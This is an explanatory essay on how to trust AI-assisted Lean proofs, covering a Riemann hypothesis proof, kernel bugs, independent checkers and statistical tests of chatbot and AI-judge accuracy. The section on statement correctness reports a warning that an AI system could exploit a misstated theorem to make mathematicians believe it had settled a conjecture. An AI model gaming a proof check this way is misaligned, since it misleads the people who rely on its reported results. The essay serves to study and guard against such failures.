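Kevin Buzzard, one of the two mathematicians who noticed the omission in Loeffler's first Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, explained how to judge such proofs in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's release and sets out four questions. In the form in which the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them, they are:

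1. Is the Lean statement the theorem that people mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Do proof checkers accept the proof?

### Is it the right statement?

The kernel doesn't check whether a statement is the one its author had in mind. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers. Lean still compiles the false version, because a false statement can be well formed.

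Nobody could prove Buzzard's version, so anyone who tried would probably discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the computer will accept a proof of it. A misstatement can also make a conjecture look disproved, as Loeffler's first version could have done. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit an oversight like this and leave mathematicians believing that it had settled a conjecture.

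Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to take apart:

| In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | Condition: s is a zero of the zeta function |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Condition: s is not −2, −4, −6, ... |
| `s ≠ 1` | Condition: s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Conclusion: the real part of s is 1/2 |

The "n + 1" is there because n can be 0, the same convention that spoils Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem.

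The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that definition long before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll had also used it to prove known facts in Lean, such as Euler's value of π²/6 at s = 2. If the definition were wrong, at least one of those proofs would probably have failed.

Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

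Sometimes the Lean code states a theorem correctly, but it isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted around 38, or 13 percent, where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, the claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

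### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a project, it turns the source files into detailed proofs and passes them to the kernel. You don't need to know the mathematics to compile a project, but a big one needs a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory compiling it. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

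Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof, and they all produced the same exported file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of one such check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not assumed a hard step without proving it.

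A claim that code compiles is much weaker evidence than a record like Sutherland's. In April 2025, a member of the Lean community's forum posted a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote that it compiled fully. Within hours, Loeffler replied in the thread *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025) that one of the first lines could not have compiled in any version of Mathlib. The file also assumed the hard parts as axioms and ended by stating a claim without proving it. That final claim was only that certain numbers on the critical line were zeros, which isn't the Riemann hypothesis because it doesn't rule out zeros elsewhere.

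The poster uploaded several new versions. In one, a wrong setting made the project's build command do nothing, so it could not have reported any errors in the proof.

### Does it prove that statement?

In a later version of the amateur proof, the main theorem was named as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement was just `True`, which Lean can prove in one word. The kernel would correctly accept such a theorem, because a theorem's name has no effect on what it states. A reader who saw the name and a message that the kernel had accepted the proof would be misled into thinking the hypothesis had been proved.

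Code can also change the statement less obviously, for instance by giving a familiar name or symbol a new meaning. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. It recommends checking these with a program called comparator, which needs a separate file where someone the user trusts has written the intended statement. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, exports it, and checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement.

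For the Riemann proof, the communities wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly, so nobody had to look through 17 million lines for a redefined symbol.

The word `True` also caused a dispute about Alpöge's proof. A critic named Nielsen noticed that a condition meant to describe some geometry was defined as `True`, and concluded that the whole proof was a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* confirms that the final theorem depends on this definition, but rejects Nielsen's conclusion. One of its examples is a proof that 5 = 2 + 3 which also carries a useless proof of `True` and remains valid. Alpöge's final theorem is still the Riemann hypothesis, with `True` as an intermediate step, whereas in the amateur proof `True`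 was the theorem itself.

Nielsen's observation may matter to someone who wants to understand the proof, since names in the code may not describe what the steps do. But misleading names can't make the theorem false if the program that checked the steps works properly.

### Do the checkers accept it, and can they be wrong?

Because Lean can export a proof as plain data, other people can write their own programs to check it. Sutherland ran several on 20 November:

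| Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 18:17 | Lean's own kernel had rechecked every module |
| 19:05 | nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepted the exported proof after about 3 minutes |
| 21:55 | lean4lean had accepted every module |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. Neither outcome counts as a rejection. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file that evening, but it had accepted that too by the time of the joint statement the next afternoon.

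These results are only as reliable as the checkers, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel had a serious bug, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted the disproof only because it failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan then used the same gap to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could also have produced a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

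A week-old copy of nanoda had also accepted the false proof, because Kumar's proof exploited a bug in nanoda as well as the one in the kernel. The nanoda bug was a different one, and its developers had already fixed it in the current version. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel bug could be exploited even with comparator. The version of lean4lean in use at the time had the same bug as the kernel, because its programmer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Proof checkers can therefore have correlated errors, as chatbots can.

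Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and would prefer a smaller kernel with less in it to go wrong, as some rival systems have. But two days later, de Moura reported that a deliberate search for bugs with a specialised AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Although none of these mistakes came from a proof that anyone had put forward, they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

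Mistakes outside the kernel can mislead people as well. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean cuts up text to make a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem appear in the editor with the blue marks that normally mean "proved". The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used. So it mattered that people exported the Riemann proof and ran separate checkers on it instead of relying on the marks.

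Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding more checkers, some of which come with proofs of their own. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one called con-leche and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof contains none. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong verdict, so there is also a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same checking method (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

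This is somewhat circular, because Lean's own kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in the kernel could have let a faulty proof through. But that would produce a false certificate for the Riemann hypothesis only if the faulty proof hid a real flaw in con-leche, Alpöge's proof contained an error that con-leche accepted because of that flaw, and nanoda and the other checkers missed the error too.

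The result rests on the output of programs that anyone can run, not on Claude's opinion of the proof. This matters because Claude helped to write the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche and ran Sutherland's checks. Another programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for repeating the checks. The fastest takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

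Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Since this many checkers accept the proof, there is no serious reason to doubt the theorem.

### The theorem and the prose about it

The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems about related functions. None of these gives the height of a zero or the size of the error in the prime count, so the certificate doesn't make the flawed explanation any more accurate. The proof even made the explanation slightly less accurate, because the words "still unproved" are now false.

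A reader could ask a chatbot to translate an explanation into Lean and see whether the result compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that it can compile even when the original explanation is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but that product is −1.) ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the Lean proof compiled. Someone who saw only that it had compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

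The second error in the flawed explanation could disappear in the same way. A chatbot asked to translate "all of its zeros have real part 1/2" into Lean might well use Mathlib's statement, which leaves out the trivial zeros. Alpöge's proof would then seem to confirm a sentence that is false as written.

The same kind of mismatch occurs in research. OpenAI published a long paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found that one lemma in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the lemma as printed. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the lemma is false, and they accept that Lean has established the main theorem.

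They also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. The proof covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how often chatbots mistranslate ordinary ones. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small practical example, in which the site's authors applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

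Systems that check written proofs step by step can be useful, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that Lean removes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates people's written proofs into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs it received to be fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it faulted about a quarter of the correct proofs. The steps in the Lean proof also have to match those in the written proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that goes straight from a to c doesn't show that either written step is right.

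Lean has confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, but a person still can't read a complete proof of it in ordinary mathematical language, and a well-written one may take a while. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves.

### Where else a computer can check the answer

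Software is the closest comparison, because a program is precise and programmers can state exactly what it should do, as with Con-leche. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Programmers have used one of Loeffler and Stoll's theorems, a formula about theta functions, in verified privacy software for Amazon Web Services.

Most software has no such proof, even when it is written in Lean. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a complete web application in the language. Lean checks proofs of a few of the application's properties each time the code builds, and ordinary tests cover the rest. Even a full proof would show only that the program meets its written specification. If the specification for a payment system didn't rule out charging a customer twice, a program that charged twice could still meet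 it.

Similar checks work for some long calculations. A program can prove that each step follows the rules of arithmetic, or produce an answer that is easy to confirm, such as the factors of a large number. Neither method can detect wrong input data.

In physics and engineering, a computer can check what follows from a set of equations, but people have to find out by experiment whether the equations describe the world. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't show that real water can reach infinite speed. Similarly, a proof can show that a bridge will hold a given load if its steel has a certain strength, but an engineer still has to test the steel.

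Most questions people ask chatbots about medicine, law or history have no formal statement. No set of axioms determines which of two drugs will suit a patient better. A computer can check the arithmetic in a drug trial report, but not whether the patients took the pills.

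## Measuring the checker with questions whose answers are known

Where a computer can't check a set of answers, an expert can often say which ones are correct. Known answers like these allow two kinds of test. One measures how often a lay checker accepts correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones. The other tests the chatbot directly, without the checker.

### Four versions of each answer

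Chatbots polish nearly everything they write, so their ordinary answers can't show whether a checker is responding to fluency or to correctness. An experimenter has to vary the two separately. For each answer, an expert prepares four versions:

1. polished and correct
2. polished and flawed
3. plain and correct
4. plain and flawed

For the Riemann hypothesis, the sample explanation and its corrected version would be the two polished texts. The plain versions would make the same claims in stiff, badly ordered sentences. The correct and flawed versions should match in length and tone, or a checker could prefer one for its style.

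Each checker sees a randomly chosen version of an answer and is not told which one it is. No checker sees two versions of the same answer, because anyone who read 14.13 in one and 21.02 in the other would know where to look.

Suppose an expert prepares 100 answers in this way and a group of non-experts gives one judgement of each version. The table shows invented acceptance rates:

| | Correct | Flawed | Average |
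|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 88% | 80% | 84% |
| Plain | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 74% | 66% | |

Polish raises acceptance by 28 percentage points and correctness raises it by 8. The group accepted 74 percent of correct answers and 66 percent of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, so its approval would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 70 to about 72 percent. The group would look much more reliable if we knew only that it had accepted 88 percent of the polished, correct answers.

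Both effects have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The effect of polish is therefore clear, but the effect of correctness could be anything from zero to about 17 points. After 400 judgements, the experimenter still can't be sure that these people detect errors at all. Halving the margin would take four times as many judgements.

Psychologists have used the same design to study explanations that mention the brain. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which people read good or bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. Experts thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse. Non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that included it, especially the bad ones. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the bad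 explanations in an earlier experiment of this kind only restated the finding.

If polish helps flawed answers more than correct ones, it narrows the gap between them, so an experimenter should calculate the likelihood ratio separately for each style. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.10 for polished answers and 1.15 for plain ones. The ratio for polished answers is the relevant one for a chatbot.

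Researchers can also measure separately how style and content affect an AI judge's choices. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), judges saw the same true answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and had to choose the more faithful one. A separate task measured how often they chose a true answer over a false one.

### Choosing the errors to plant

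The result of such a test depends on which errors the expert plants. In studies of peer review, even specialists missed many planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In a 1998 study that *The Peer Review Process* describes, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. These counts don't show how often the same reviewers would object to something correct, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

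Engineers did much better in *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of engineering problems for testing chatbots. Three experts in each of five branches reviewed 30 problem templates with four defective ones mixed in. All fifteen experts rejected all four defective templates in their branch. It probably helped that they solved an example from each template by hand before seeing its answer, but the task may also have been easier because the items were much shorter than a medical paper.

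Planted errors can also show what kinds of error a check misses. Gull and colleagues took 60 solutions with correct results and misstated a rule in each. Their automatic checks, which compare numbers, flagged none of the solutions, and four AI judges called at most about a third errors. An average over all kinds of error would hide this weakness. For explanations of the Riemann hypothesis, an expert could plant equal numbers of wrong definitions, missing exceptions, wrong numbers, wrong consequences and outdated claims, and report the results for each kind separately.

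Errors that an expert invents may be easier or harder to notice than a chatbot's own. It is safer to take real chatbot answers in which an expert has found errors, and fix the errors to make the correct versions.

### What a measured checker can measure

Once someone has measured a checker's two acceptance rates, they can try to use the checker to estimate a chatbot's accuracy across many answers. Let t be the acceptance rate for correct answers, f the rate for flawed ones, and a the share of all the chatbot's answers that the checker accepts. Solving the earlier formula for the share approved then gives:

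accuracy = (a − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI judges. One of the paper's examples is a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, this judge accepts 60 percent of all its answers, and the formula gives the true share of correct ones: (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

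The non-experts in the invented example have t = 0.74 and f = 0.66. Suppose they judge a chatbot whose answers have the same mix of polished and plain writing as the test. They would accept 66 percent of its answers if all were wrong and 74 percent if all were right, a difference of only eight points. A drop in the acceptance rate from 72 to 70 percent would therefore lower the estimated accuracy from 75 to 50 percent.

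With 500 judgements, the acceptance rate has a margin of error of about four points. Dividing that margin by t − f, which is 0.08, gives a margin of about 49 points for accuracy, so an estimate of 75 percent is compatible with any accuracy from 26 to 100 percent.

Even that margin assumes the experimenter knows t and f exactly. In the example, each is estimated from 200 judgements, and allowing for that uncertainty widens the margin to about 78 points. Even with unlimited verdicts on the chatbot's answers, the margin would still be about 61 points, because t and f would be as uncertain as before. If t and f are equal, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

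For the engineering students who judged GPT-5.1's solutions, the gap between t and f was 71 points. If both rates were known exactly, 500 judgements from such students would measure accuracy to within about six points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem with a real AI judge. When the model Mistral Large judged biology answers from another model, Gemma 3, the gap between t and f was only about 9 points, and the margins on the corrected estimates of Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100 percent.

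### Acceptance rates that don't carry over

Mistral Large was better at judging another model, Qwen 2.5, with a gap of 38 points. So a judge's acceptance rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on these questions. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same pair of acceptance rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a margin of error that excluded zero.

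The non-experts in the invented example show how this can happen. Their rates of 74 and 66 percent are averages over polished and plain answers. Suppose they judge a chatbot that writes only polished answers, 75 percent of them correct. They would accept 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 80 = 86 percent, and the formula would give the chatbot an accuracy of (0.86 − 0.66)/0.08 = 250 percent. This result is obviously wrong because it is impossible, but a smaller mismatch could produce a believable figure that is just as misleading.

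A checker can also reject more correct work when the work is long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that assessed AI agents' work on websites. The judges accepted 84 to 88 percent of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. Something other than length may explain part of the drop.

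Ameur and colleagues then simulated a comparison of four agents. Correcting every agent's score with the same two rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. When experts instead marked a random sample of each agent's work and used the differences between their marks and the judge's verdicts to correct the rest, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

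Sometimes a person knows only that a checker's rates fall within certain limits. For example, the non-experts might accept at least 74 percent of correct answers and reject at least 34 percent of flawed ones. If they accept 72 percent of all the chatbot's answers, Chen and colleagues' formulas put its accuracy between 18 and 97 percent. According to *Noisy but Valid* (2026), the statistical guarantees of a related method can fail if a judge is worse than the assumed limits.

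### Combining a few expert marks with many verdicts

In work first released in April 2026, Shen and colleagues bound the judge's acceptance rates and use these bounds to estimate accuracy. Their method has three steps:

1. An expert and the judge both mark a small set of answers.
2. These marks give a range of plausible values for each of the judge's two rates.
3. A program finds the accuracy and the two rates that best fit the expert's marks and a much larger set of the judge's verdicts, keeping the rates within their ranges.

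They tested this on harmful text, for example by estimating how often a model produced unsafe answers. The average squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with the best existing methods, and up to about 30 percent lower when they also let the rates vary with the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few expert marks. The ranges limit the judge's rates and don't guarantee that the accuracy lies between two values. Ranges that are narrow and wrong bias the estimate.

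How much the extra verdicts help depends on how good the judge is. Shen and colleagues give a formula for the simpler method without ranges. If verdicts vastly outnumber expert marks, and n is the number of expert marks, then:

variance = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − ρ²) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the non-experts in the example, with a chatbot that is right 75 percent of the time, ρ² is about 0.006. Adding an unlimited number of their verdicts to an expert's 100 marks would help about as much as adding 0.6 of an expert mark. For the engineering students, ρ² is about 0.4, and adding their verdicts would help about as much as adding 66 expert marks.

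Lee and colleagues ask whether an expert should spend time measuring a judge's rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction or marking the chatbot's answers directly. If the judge is equally good with correct and incorrect answers, and its verdicts are free, measuring it is the better choice only if it is right at least 85 percent of the time. For a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 93 percent. None of the seven AI judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots was good enough, though one was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

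### Marking the chatbot's answers directly

Most people would find it simpler to have an expert mark a random sample of the chatbot's answers. If 75 of 100 are correct, the chatbot's accuracy on questions of that kind is probably between about 66 and 83 percent. Marking those 100 answers is far more informative than collecting 500 verdicts from the non-experts.

The questions should be a random sample of those people really ask, and the expert should decide in advance how many to mark. Ameur and colleagues ran a simulation that calculated an ordinary 95 percent margin of error after every answer, up to 3,000 answers. Only 53.5 percent of the runs had the true accuracy inside every margin. Anyone who stops as soon as the result looks good is therefore likely to be misled. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks, but they give wider margins.

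Writing down the correct answers lets other people reuse the test. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses 991 questions from Reddit about broken phones, computers and storage drives. Three technicians, each with over ten years of experience, wrote the solutions, and three others reviewed them. The reviewers changed only 3.13 percent of the solutions, mostly to make the steps clearer. They might have disagreed more often if they had written their own solutions before reading the originals.

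Even a good answer key can be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), an AI judge compared 624 answers with reference answers. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. These mistakes would make accuracy look about ten percentage points lower than it was. An expert with limited time should therefore recheck the answers marked wrong before those marked right.

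### Problems with computed answers

In some subjects, a program can produce the questions and their answers. Each of EngTrace's 150 templates is a short program that chooses realistic values, writes an engineering problem and computes its solution, including every intermediate result. One template asks for the volume of a chemical reactor. A mistake in a template would affect every problem it generates, so experts had to approve every template, which took six rounds. AI judges had already passed 147 of the 150 templates, but most of the experts in the relevant branch of engineering initially rejected 15 of those.

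Gull and colleagues report two measures of how often the experts agreed about approving templates, 0.914 and 0.589, where 1 is perfect agreement. They say the second is lower because the experts approved nearly every template, which causes that measure to count much of their agreement as chance.

They also compared the program's marks with experts' marks. On 300 answers, the two agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right, partly right or wrong. In a later check on other models, experts confirmed 160 of 166 "correct" verdicts but only 75 of 86 "incorrect" ones, so here too the program was less reliable when it marked an answer wrong.

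Several problems generated from the same template can show how consistent a chatbot is. GPT-5.4 mini got about 97 percent of the final answers right, but it solved all 15 problems for only 72 percent of the templates. A test with one problem per template would not have revealed this. A correct answer can also come from working that contains a mistake. For one model, the program flagged a calculation in 23 percent of the correct answers, and when an expert reviewed a set of such flags, about nine in ten were real mistakes.

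A reader with the mpmath library could build a small test without an expert by choosing random numbers up to 1,000 and asking a chatbot for the heights of the corresponding zeta zeros. This would catch errors like the 21.02 in the sample, but it would not show whether the chatbot mentions the trivial zeros when it explains the hypothesis.

### Questions with a false premise

An expert can also plant the error in the question. Each error in the sample explanation can become a false premise:

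| False premise | Matching question with a true premise |
|---|---|
| Why is the first zero above the axis at height 21.02? | Why is the first zero above the axis at height 14.13? |
| Why does the hypothesis keep the error in the prime count near log x? | Why does the hypothesis keep the error in the prime count near √x·log x? |
| Why do the zeros at −2 and −4 have real part 1/2? | Why don't the zeros at −2 and −4 contradict the hypothesis? |

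A good answer to a question on the left corrects its false premise. The expert writes the correction in advance, so a non-expert can mark the replies by looking for it. The questions on the right, whose premises are true, are needed because a chatbot that objected to every premise would otherwise get a perfect score. The likelihood ratio for the chatbot's objections is the rate at which it objects to false premises divided by the rate at which it objects to true ones.

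Passing shows that a chatbot doesn't just go along with mistakes like these, but it could still make its own when the question contains none. The expert's false premises may also be easier to spot than the confused ones that beginners write.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a chatbot answers all 20 questions in a test correctly. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^20. At an error rate of 14 percent, the probability is about 5 percent, so the result is good reason to reject higher error rates, but not lower ones.

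For n questions, the limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large the limit is close to 3/n.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest error rate still compatible | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These limits apply to the questions in the test. If an expert checks 300 separate claims and finds no errors, up to 1 percent of the chatbot's claims could still be false. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 13 percent of explanations with fourteen claims would contain at least one error.

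The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about fusion research and had three AI judges mark the answers. The researchers reviewed 30 of the judges' verdicts and agreed with them all. If those verdicts were independent, the limit would be about 10 percent. But they covered only ten questions, and if the judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another, the limit is closer to the 26 percent for ten trials. The judges were not perfect. In another case, one gave full marks to an answer in which the other two had found a serious physics error.

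The experts who rejected every planted defect in EngTrace are a similar case. Their 60 correct rejections suggest that they miss at most 5 percent of defects, but those rejections covered only 20 different defects.

### From tested questions to untested ones

A test result applies to a new question only if the chatbot is about as likely to answer that question correctly as the ones in the test. Several differences between the new question and the test questions can make this untrue.

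**Difficulty.** In EngTrace, on average across the models, each additional intermediate result in a solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, so five more would multiply the odds by about 2.6. Models that do equally well on short problems can differ on long ones. When a solution had at least six intermediate results, the five best models failed at most 6 percent of the time and the five worst failed 10 to 25 percent.

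A chatbot's test score depends on how well known the tested facts are. Suppose again that a chatbot is right about 95 percent of well-known facts and 60 percent of obscure ones. It would score about 88 percent on a test with 80 well-known facts and 20 obscure ones, but someone whose questions are half obscure would get correct answers only 77.5 percent of the time. The tester should report the two scores separately so that others can weight them to match their own questions.

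Accuracy also depends on the language and the exact subject. Rahman and colleagues translated their repair questions into Bangla and found that all six models gave worse answers. Phone repair was harder for the models than computer repair or data recovery. A score for "repair questions" in English would therefore overstate how well a model answers a question about a phone in Bangla.

**Answers in the training data.** If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a chatbot may have learned them during training and do worse on new questions of equal difficulty. Generating fresh problems reduces this risk. Gull and colleagues also reworded some of their questions and found no significant change in any model's score, so the models probably had not memorised the wording. However, the rewording kept the same numbers and problem structure. An expert can avoid most of this risk by writing new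 questions and keeping them private.

**Changes to the model.** The guarantees that Ameur and colleagues prove for repeated testing apply only to a system that stays the same. Developers often update chatbots, and even a change of settings can matter. GPT-5.4 mini's score on EngTrace rose by 11.8 points when it used medium reasoning effort instead of its default. A tester should record the model version, the settings and the date, and repeat a private set of questions after each update. Fifty questions would probably reveal a fall from 95 to 75 percent, but could easily miss one from 95 to 90.

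### What an expert's hour buys

The time an expert needs varies with the subject. For a rough comparison, suppose an expert takes six minutes to mark an answer, half an hour to prepare four versions of an answer, three minutes to write a pair of questions, one with a true premise and one with a false premise, and five hours to write and test a problem template.

| Design | One hour of an expert's time | What the results measure |
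|---|---|---|
| Four versions | 2 answers in four versions | Whether checkers respond to correctness or polish |
| Marking a random sample | 10 marked answers | The chatbot's accuracy on questions of that kind |
| Problem templates | A fifth of a template | Accuracy and consistency on one type of calculation |
| False premises | 20 pairs of questions | Whether the chatbot corrects mistakes in a question |

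At these speeds, the 100 answers in the invented example would take 50 hours to prepare, and the experimenter would learn that the checkers' approval is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the same 50 hours, the expert could mark 500 of the chatbot's answers and measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points.

The four-version design can still be worth the effort for an organisation that relies on the same people to approve thousands of answers. The organisation can reuse the prepared answers to test new checkers, or to see whether training or a different procedure helps. Someone who only wants to know how far to trust a chatbot on one subject should have the expert use the first hour to mark ten randomly chosen answers. If three of them are wrong, the chatbot makes mistakes on that subject, and if none are, its error rate could still be as high as 26 percent.
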